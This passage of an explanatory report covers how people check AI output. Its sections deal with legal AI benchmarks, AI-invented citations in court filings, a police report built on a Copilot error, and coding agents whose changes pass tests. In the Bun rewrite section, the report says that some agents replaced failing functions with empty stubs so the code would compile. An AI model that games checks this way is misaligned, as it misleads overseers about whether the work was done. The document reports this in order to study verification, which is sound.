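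However, the market leaders are missing from the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results published. If vendors can withdraw afterwards, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

The newest independent results come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, wrote the 120 private tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs them. In a typical task, the model receives a company's contracts and has to report on every clause that a change of ownership would trigger. Three language models grade the work against a checklist. A task earns credit only if the work meets every item and contains no *material hallucination*, an error that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. These were some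 of the results in late 2026:

| Model | Tasks fully passed | Checklist items met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

A model can meet 94% of the items and still fail four tasks in five because each task has many items. If a task had 30 independent items, for example, a model that met each one 94.4% of the time would meet them all 18% of the time ($0.944^{30} \approx 0.18$).

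Muse Spark 1.3 met more checklist items than any other model among the top 15 entries but also averaged more than one material hallucination per task. A firm that checked reports only for completeness would rank it first.

Astra for Law, by contrast, failed 79 of every 100 tasks but produced only about 3 material hallucinations per 100, so hallucinations can explain at most about 3 of those failures. In the rest, it missed at least one checklist item. Some of those misses will be mistakes in analysis, but many are presumably omissions, such as a contract that the report should have covered. If so, the best systems now rarely invent things in this kind of work, and a reviewer can find their remaining errors only by going through the contracts independently.

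The test's hallucination check compares the work with the supplied files, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents case law. Artificial Analysis gives no score for human lawyers, and the test is too new to show a trend. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that, in the first version, the best model fully passed 14.2% of tasks and 13 of the 28 models passed none, but that version had no hallucination check and its scores aren't comparable with later ones.

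Demir tested what a model does when the right authority isn't available. The test uses 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of five statements gives that case's *holding*, the point of law it decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a newer type of model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, did so in 30%.

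Jev chose "none" for 26% of the passages that did include the right holding, while every generative model did so for fewer than 8%. Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices on the altered passages than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious generative model, but at least 660 more unnecessary abstentions on the others. That is about five extra lookups for each wrong holding avoided, which is probably worthwhile for a lawyer who might otherwise cite the wrong case to a judge. Demir ran the generative models at low reasoning settings and most of them were small, so leading models may do better.

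### What the count of court decisions shows

Demir's count comes from a database belonging to Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In October 2026 it held 2,203 matters, of which 1,264 dated from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for something it didn't support, and searching for each case name would not have been enough to catch this.

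Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though he makes exceptions for some judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Often nobody has admitted using AI, so the court infers it. He invites readers to send in cases, and many entries credit the person who found them.

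Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis by LawDistrict, a commercial firm, of 3,609 errors. The analysis classifies 53% as invented cases, 26% as misdescribed cases and 20% as false quotations. Omitted authorities don't appear in this breakdown, probably because a judge who notices a missing case has little reason to blame AI for it.

People representing themselves account for 60% of the US cases, but professionals make these errors too. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order, in a case where both the prosecutor's filings and the order contained AI errors. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Other entries from that month attribute invented cases to CoCounsel and LexisNexis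 products. Those attributions may rest on the lawyers' own explanations, which deserve some caution. One New York lawyer, for example, blamed a computer virus.

None of this gives an error rate. Let $N$ be the number of filings that people prepared with AI in a year, $e$ the share that contained an invented or misdescribed authority, and $d$ the share of those that a court noticed and the database picked up. The number of recorded matters is then $N \times e \times d$, and only that product is known. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were 1 million such filings in 2026 and the database picked up 10% of the bad ones. The error rate would be

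$$e = \frac{1{,}264}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10} \approx 1.3\%.$$

With 10 million filings and a 50% chance of being picked up, the rate would be about 0.025%, or one-fiftieth of that. The database is equally consistent with both rates. It could be growing because tools are getting worse, more people are using them, or judges are checking more citations.

The count also depends on how hard people look for cases. Without the 1,264 matters from 2026, the database has 939 from earlier years, over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found many of the older decisions later. Other trackers use different rules. A British one, described in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October 2026 but includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

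### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, filed an emergency motion containing AI errors in New York's federal bankruptcy court, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The firm had AI policies and training in place at the time. It represented people appointed by authorities in the British Virgin Islands to oversee the liquidated assets of the Prince Group, a business at the centre of a fraud case.

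A Sullivan & Cromwell motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist (Legal Cheek, 2026). Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing law firm, found the errors and reported them in a public filing. On 18 April, Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised in a letter to Chief Judge Martin Glenn and attached a list of the mistakes.

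Sullivan & Cromwell requires lawyers to complete a training course before they can use AI tools. The course tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to a New York Times report carried by The Star, *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). But Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm didn't properly review the citations in a court filing or follow its own protocols. The firm's standard review before filing also failed to catch the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

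Simple checks would have caught the errors in the motion. A database search would have exposed the invented case, checking the Bankruptcy Code would have exposed the misquotation, and reading the decisions would have exposed the misdescriptions. The firm had access to all of these sources. The urgency of the motion may have left little time for checking, though that is a guess.

The other side found the errors within days because it had a strong reason to read every citation. The firm then re-reviewed its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it believed to be AI-related, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). No opposing counsel reads an internal memo or a report to a client, so the same mistakes could go unnoticed for much longer.

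### What courts require of lawyers

Lawyers were responsible for their citations long before AI. Most US jurisdictions have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. Magesh and colleagues point to two that apply directly to AI: Rule 1.1, which requires competence, and Rule 5.3, which requires lawyers to supervise work that non-lawyers do for them.

Newer court rules and proposals specify what must be verified in a filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The docket number, SC2026-0673, suggests the state is Florida. According to Demir, Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. California's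 state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. California also requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of AI.

Courts punish violations unevenly. Charlotin's database includes two examples from April 2026. A federal court in New York fined a lawyer $2,500 over seven invented cases. Alabama's Supreme Court imposed $17,200 in costs on a lawyer over five invented cases and three false quotations, restricted the lawyer's filings and referred the lawyer to the state bar.

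A search can confirm that an authority exists, but a lawyer has to read it to be sure of citing it accurately. None of the new rules deals with omitted authorities. The model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly withhold a directly adverse decision from the controlling jurisdiction, but this doesn't cover a lawyer who is unaware of the decision because an AI tool missed it. Only the general duty of competence then applies, and it doesn't specify how much independent research is enough.

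## A police report that cited a football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a safety panel in Birmingham a written report that mentioned a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, and West Ham United. No such match had ever taken place. The force's intelligence manager had got the claim seven weeks earlier from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and the chief constable gave Parliament two other explanations before he found this out. An opposing lawyer may want to find a false citation in a court filing, but nobody seems to have questioned this claim as it passed from an email into an operational plan, a senior officers' meeting and a formal report.

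### The decision to exclude the away fans

Maccabi were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council convened a safety advisory group, a panel of police and other local bodies that advises on the conditions for holding an event. The police had three levels of command. A gold commander set the strategy, a silver commander turned it into a tactical plan, and bronze commanders ran parts of the operation.

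The force at first planned for Maccabi fans to attend. According to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), it changed its position after a video meeting on 1 October with Dutch police commanders who had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Home Secretary commissioned the preliminary review from Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, and it draws on about 200 documents and 20 interviews.

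On 16 October, the group advised Aston Villa not to provide tickets to away fans. The Prime Minister called this the wrong decision, and the group arranged to meet again on 24 October. Its chair asked the force for a written report and said the group would rely on it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". That report, dated 23 October, cited the football match that never took place.

### From a Copilot search to a formal report

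In a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, explained how the claim reached the report. On 5 September 2025, the intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results that day to the silver commander, who noted them in the tactical plan. The intelligence manager also presented the results at the first gold meeting, on 17 September. The match then appeared in the written report, 48 days after the search.

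The report said the match took place on 9 November 2023 in the UEFA Europa Conference League. According to UK Parliament's transcript of a committee hearing on 1 December 2025, Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played Olympiacos of Greece that day. He thought Maccabi had been playing a Ukrainian team. The invented match therefore involved two real clubs and a date on which West Ham did play, so an officer who half-remembered that West Ham were in Europe that autumn would have had no reason to doubt it.

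Whether the match took place was a public and stable fact, unlike a firm's notice period, and anyone could have checked it in a list of past results. A phone call to the Metropolitan Police would also have exposed the error. As Lord Mann pointed out, they would have had a record of how Maccabi's fans behaved if the team had played in London two years earlier. He said Maccabi's last match in the UK was against Chelsea, with 3,000 Maccabi fans present, and the one before that was at Stoke. The intelligence manager's question was useful, because the right answer would have pointed the force to evidence of how the fans had behaved in England.

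Neither Guildford's letter nor Cooke's review quotes the prompt or Copilot's reply, so readers can't tell whether Copilot searched the web, linked to a source or warned that it might be wrong. The letter also doesn't specify whether the email to the silver commander mentioned Copilot.

Guildford wrote that the force's dedicated football officer had also run a Google search. If that search returned a different match, somebody missed a warning. The same false match would have looked like independent confirmation, but it might not have meant much, because Google often puts an AI-written summary above its results.

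The silver commander wrote the report for the 24 October meeting, and Cooke found that it had approval from the most senior level of the force. The bronze commander for intelligence did not help prepare it, and some of the material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. That is a serious failing, but it may not explain this error, because the false match came from the intelligence manager.

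### Three explanations in six weeks

At the December hearing, Lord Mann read out the passage and told MPs that the match had never happened. Guildford agreed that it was "completely wrong" and said he had been told it came from "social media scraping". When an MP suggested that an AI search had produced it, he replied, "No, not at all."

On 6 January 2026, he gave the committee a second explanation. He said the match came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). He had told Cooke's inspectors the same thing, but another interviewee from the force told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

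The third explanation was correct. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* quotes Guildford's letter of correction, in which he apologised and wrote that he had learned of the Copilot search only the previous Friday, 9 January. That was 18 weeks after the search.

The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But it found that people inside the force had disclosed by 6 January that AI had been used, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier, so he had a reason and the time to find out.

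The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford and Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara did not initially know of it. Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* includes a statement to MPs that the force was considering AI at the time but had not yet approved it. Someone who uses an unapproved tool has a reason to keep quiet about it, so a rule against AI can hide where a claim came from. There is no evidence that this was the motive here.

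Ordinary copying had also separated the claim from its source. It came from a search on 5 September, and by 23 October it was in a police intelligence report, alongside information from Dutch commanders and official inquiries. A reader who knew that it came from a chatbot might have checked it, but the members of the safety advisory group knew only that it came from the police force. Even the chief constable couldn't identify the source when MPs asked.

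### Whether the false claims supported the ban

The false match did not help the case for a ban, so that does not explain why it survived. The passage that Lord Mann read out described the match as Maccabi's last competitive appearance in the UK and alleged no disorder. If anything, a recent visit to London with no mention of trouble would have been a small point in the fans' favour. At the time of the search, nearly four weeks before the meeting with the Dutch police, the force still expected away fans to attend.

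Lord Mann disagreed. He thought the force had fitted its evidence to a solution it had already chosen, and that the nonexistent match near the start of the report summed this up. His criticism is fair for other parts of the report, but the match more likely survived because the report's argument did not depend on it. When an MP asked why the force had not contacted the Metropolitan Police about the match, Guildford said he believed it was because the information was "irrelevant". People tend to check the claims that matter to an argument, so an AI error in a line of background can get through.

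Other claims from Copilot did help the case for a ban. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the violence in Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Some AI-sourced material was in a letter that the then gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the group advised the ban. The letter alleged that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The committee doesn't identify which of the letter's claims came from Copilot, and outsiders can't check because its evidence is confidential.

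Cooke concluded that the force had shown *confirmation bias*, meaning it gave more weight to information that agreed with what it already believed. This bias makes AI errors harder to catch when they agree with the reader's view. An officer who already thinks the fans are dangerous has little reason to check a claim that they threw people into a river.

The origin of the river claim is now very hard to establish. At the December hearing, Guildford said that Dutch commanders had told one of his chief inspectors about it. The Dutch police deny that it happened. Nobody recorded the meeting. Eight days later, on 9 October, the chief inspector wrote up his handwritten notes in an email, and he did not keep the originals. The claim could have come from a misunderstanding during the call, from Copilot or from both. With the original notes and a saved copy of the Copilot reply, an investigator could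 probably have found out which in an afternoon.

### How much of the affair was due to AI

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributes only the first to AI:

| Claim in the written report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said they deployed 1,200 |
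| Over 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
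| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

People could have made several of these errors without AI. Guildford said the figure of 5,000 was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about how many officers the whole event would need over several days. The Dutch commanders recalled mentioning 5,000 as the number deployed in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. Lord Mann thought the figure of 500–600 fans came from adding 400 who had been in a casino to a separate group of 50 to 70 who had clashed with taxi drivers.

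The false match also reached the group too late to affect its first decision. The group advised the ban on 16 October and received the written report containing the match eight days later. Cooke reviewed recordings of the force's spoken briefings on 7 and 16 October and found the first largely accurate. The second contained neither the errors in the letter of 10 October nor the further errors in the written report. PC Gamer's headline, which blamed the decision on AI "making stuff up", therefore overstates AI's role. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* is closer when it describes the decision as partly informed by Copilot.

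AI may still have contributed in other ways. Cooke observes that the gold and silver commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose to recommend a ban, even if they didn't repeat them aloud. The committee's evidence about the letter of 10 October suggests that some of those inaccuracies came from Copilot. How much they influenced the commanders is unknown. The commanders also had real grounds for concern, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham had called on others to "arm themselves" before the match.

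The force's other failings had nothing to do with Copilot. It did not consult the local Jewish community before recommending the ban, but told the safety advisory group that it had. In public, it stressed the behaviour of Maccabi fans and left out the threat to them. It gave the group sensitive intelligence that it should have removed from the report. The committee also faulted the group for accepting the force's case too readily, since what happened in Amsterdam was on public record.

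### Consequences and new rules

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament on 14 January that she had no confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026). Jacques (2026) reports in *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations* that he had retired by 19 January, blaming a "political and media frenzy". In a statement quoted in Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the force apologised but denied any deliberate distortion. The police watchdog was still investigating in August, when it named Guildford and confirmed that three officers and a staff member were also under investigation (IOPC, 2026).

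The inspectorate published its full report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put strong quality checks around any intelligence or risk assessment prepared with AI. It also recommended that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI tools and treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification. West Midlands Police has said that it now bars AI from similar intelligence work.

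The duty to declare AI use would do the most to prevent a claim's origin from being lost, provided that the declaration stays with the claim. If the report's cover had only stated that officers had used AI, the group would not have known which of its eight or nine pages to check. A note beside the match, such as "Copilot search, 5 September, not checked", would have shown them, but only if the silver commander had copied it from the email into the plan and from the plan into the report. The force's ban looks weaker on its own, because Copilot was already unauthorised in September 2025 and the intelligence manager used it anyway.

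### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consultancy Deloitte made a similar mistake in its review of an Australian government computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Its report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of.

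Deloitte issued a corrected version in October that disclosed for the first time that the team had used a GPT-4o tool. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. If the findings held up without the false references, those references had made the report look better researched than it was.

In both cases an outsider caught the error because he knew the subject. Rudge knew his colleague's work, and Lord Mann had been at Maccabi's match against Chelsea. The organisations' own reviewers could have looked the claims up, but nothing in the text showed that AI had supplied them.

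## Software changes that pass their tests

If AI's work can go without human checking anywhere, software is the most likely place, because developers write *tests*, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. A computer can run thousands of them on every proposed change. West Midlands Police had no similar tool to reject a football match that never took place.

### What a test checks

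Developers call a proposed change a *pull request*. It lists the lines its author wants to add or remove, so that colleagues can review them before *merging* the change into the main version. A server usually runs the project's *test suite*, its whole collection of tests, first. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, *maintainers* decide what to merge.

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to write a function that works out when a contract ends after one side gives notice. One test might be:

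```python
assert contract_end(notice_given=date(2026, 3, 4)) == date(2026, 6, 2)
```

The second date is 90 days after the first. If the agent assumed a 30-day notice period, its function would return 3 April and the test would fail, exposing the error without anyone reading the code.

But the test covers only what somebody thought to check. Suppose the firm moves any end date that falls on a weekend to the following Monday. 2 June 2026 is a Tuesday, so a function that ignores this rule still passes. A function with the notice period fixed at 90 days also passes, even if the firm's other programs read each contract's notice period from a database. The tests would still pass if the agent had copied 200 lines from elsewhere in the firm's code, and the next developer to correct one copy would probably miss the other.

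### Changes that passed the tests but not the maintainers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human judgment. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's work passed hidden tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff examined 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge.

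That sounds damning, but 11 of the 15 had failed their tests anyway. With only four passing changes, the result says little about how often a passing change is good enough. Even if half of all passing changes were ready to merge, four rejections in a row would happen about 6% of the time. The faults that the reviewers found are more informative:

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
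|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Outside the core function, changes that passed the tests had about as many faults as changes that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task. METR chose projects whose developers discuss everything in public and checked that no task required private knowledge, so missing context doesn't explain the faults. An agent would presumably do worse in a company where some conventions aren't written down.

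METR's staff did not maintain these projects, however, and they knew that an AI had written the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) dealt with both problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests to check whether a fix works. Four active maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which changes were written by AI.

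The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so even work that a project once merged can fail a second review. METR therefore reports the models' results as a share of this baseline. Let $P$ be the average share of issues on which a model passed the tests, and $M$ the share on which the maintainers also accepted its change. METR reports two gaps, one raw and one adjusted for the baseline:

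$$P - M = 34.9 \text{ points}, \qquad P - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2 \text{ points}.$$

Together these give $P \approx 58\%$ and $M \approx 23\%$. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the changes that had passed the tests, compared with a baseline of 68% for human-written changes. Adjusted for that baseline, the rejection rate for passing changes is about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half. The baseline comes from 47 changes and is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the adjusted rejection rate could be between about 28% and 51%.

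Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the issue, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons shifted as models improved. Claude 4 Opus passed the maintainers' review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

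The adjusted gap between test results and maintainers' decisions also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so it's unclear whether the larger gap came from a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which would normally count against a change. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the rejection rate will have fallen somewhat with newer models, but the study still gives good reason not to assume that a change that passes its tests is ready to use.

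### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail a change that does everything that was asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

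In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of solving the problem. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other defects.

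When a test requires a function name that the task description omits, a model can pass only by guessing the name or having seen it before. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of some original fixes. A model won't have seen a firm's private code, so its scores on public problems may overstate how well it will do on that code.

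OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found similar faults in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that these faults recur because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and such tests can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same problem. Many firms would have the same problem if they reused their old tests to grade an AI agent.

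OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it gains if people blame the tests for its models' failures. But it also helped create SWE-bench Verified and reported that its own model had been exposed to some of the answers, which lowers the value of its past scores.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that valid fixes fail the tests more often than METR found. METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. When it checked 31 such changes on 27 issues, it found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that models tended to fail, and a change that fails a bad test may also have real faults. But METR didn't choose its 31 changes at random, so its study may have somewhat underrated the models.

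### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Tests did far more of the checking when Anthropic's Claude rewrote Bun, a program developers use to run JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude converted Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner, who created Bun and was the only engineer supervising the work, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

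Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many of them because Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner wanted the new code to mirror the old as closely as possible, and he spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before the rewrite began. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. When one copy wrote a change, at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

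None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and when Sumner told the agents to get everything to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but didn't do the job. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the agents moved on to the test suite. Within two days of its first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the rewrite on 14 May, once every test passed on all six versions of the supported operating systems. He reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

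Bun's tests avoided the main faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. They were written in TypeScript and checked Bun from the outside, so they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in or its internal function names. The old version already passed them. They were unusually thorough, with over 60,000 tests that made 1.39 million checks on one version of Linux. If a test left some behaviour unclear, the agents could check the Zig code for the right behaviour. Most software changes have no such reference, because their purpose is to make a program do something new.

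Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust removes from the version shipped to users, so the feature worked in developers' builds but broke for users.

Another fault arose because the agent had set the size of a storage block to a placeholder of 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later stage would supply the real value. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. Presumably no test used that many files.

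Nineteen faults in half a million lines is very few, about one for every 28,000, but the figure includes only faults found by July. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up software that feeds random input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read files. That software had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Sumner also lists benefits of the new version, including fixes for 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

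Sumner has an obvious interest in the result. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Some outside confirmation comes from Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. In July he found that his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, contained the Rust version of Bun. This shows that Anthropic relied on the rewrite in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how many faults remained. At that point, Bun's own users could still get the new version only as a preview.

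Readers of the account could also easily underrate the human contribution. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, corrected their instructions and read much of the code alongside the original. He had written the first version of Bun, so few people could have judged the translation better. The change added over a million lines, and he did not read all of them, but the tests made that defensible.

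A rewrite that passes its tests can also fall out of date. In November 2026, Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, on other people's Rust rewrites of it. Stenberg's team had fixed over 200 bugs in about three weeks, and none of the rewrites had those fixes. Bun avoided this problem because its own team switched to the new version.

### Twice as many changes, fewer human reviews

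Most companies don't have Bun's tests or its original author watching the agents, but they can still produce code much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

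By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI had written about 90% of them. AI may not have caused all of the rise. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI increased output 1.46-fold. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

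The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table gives the shares for human review. Its last two columns, calculated from the published figures, scale those shares to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end.

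| Human review | Share before | Share in April 2026 | Number before | Number in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew ninefold. An approval without comment might follow a careful reading or a glance, and the records don't show which.

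Other data suggest, less clearly, that this company isn't alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people in 224 organisations typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, but cautions that maintainers may have looked at some of them without leaving a comment.

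At the company He and colleagues studied, the drop in human review had no visible effect on the usual signs of trouble. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, although the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality in any case, because the reviews that decide it had become lighter. A better measure is the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo a change after it has been merged, and that share fell slightly.

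Flat revert rates are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI-written changes had regularly crashed the product, developers would have undone many of them, and the share of reverts should have risen. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a correction. Duplicated code and ignored conventions rarely lead to a revert, because they cause problems only months later, when somebody has to alter the code. Similarly, no one would revert a report that used the wrong definition of a customer until someone questioned the number.

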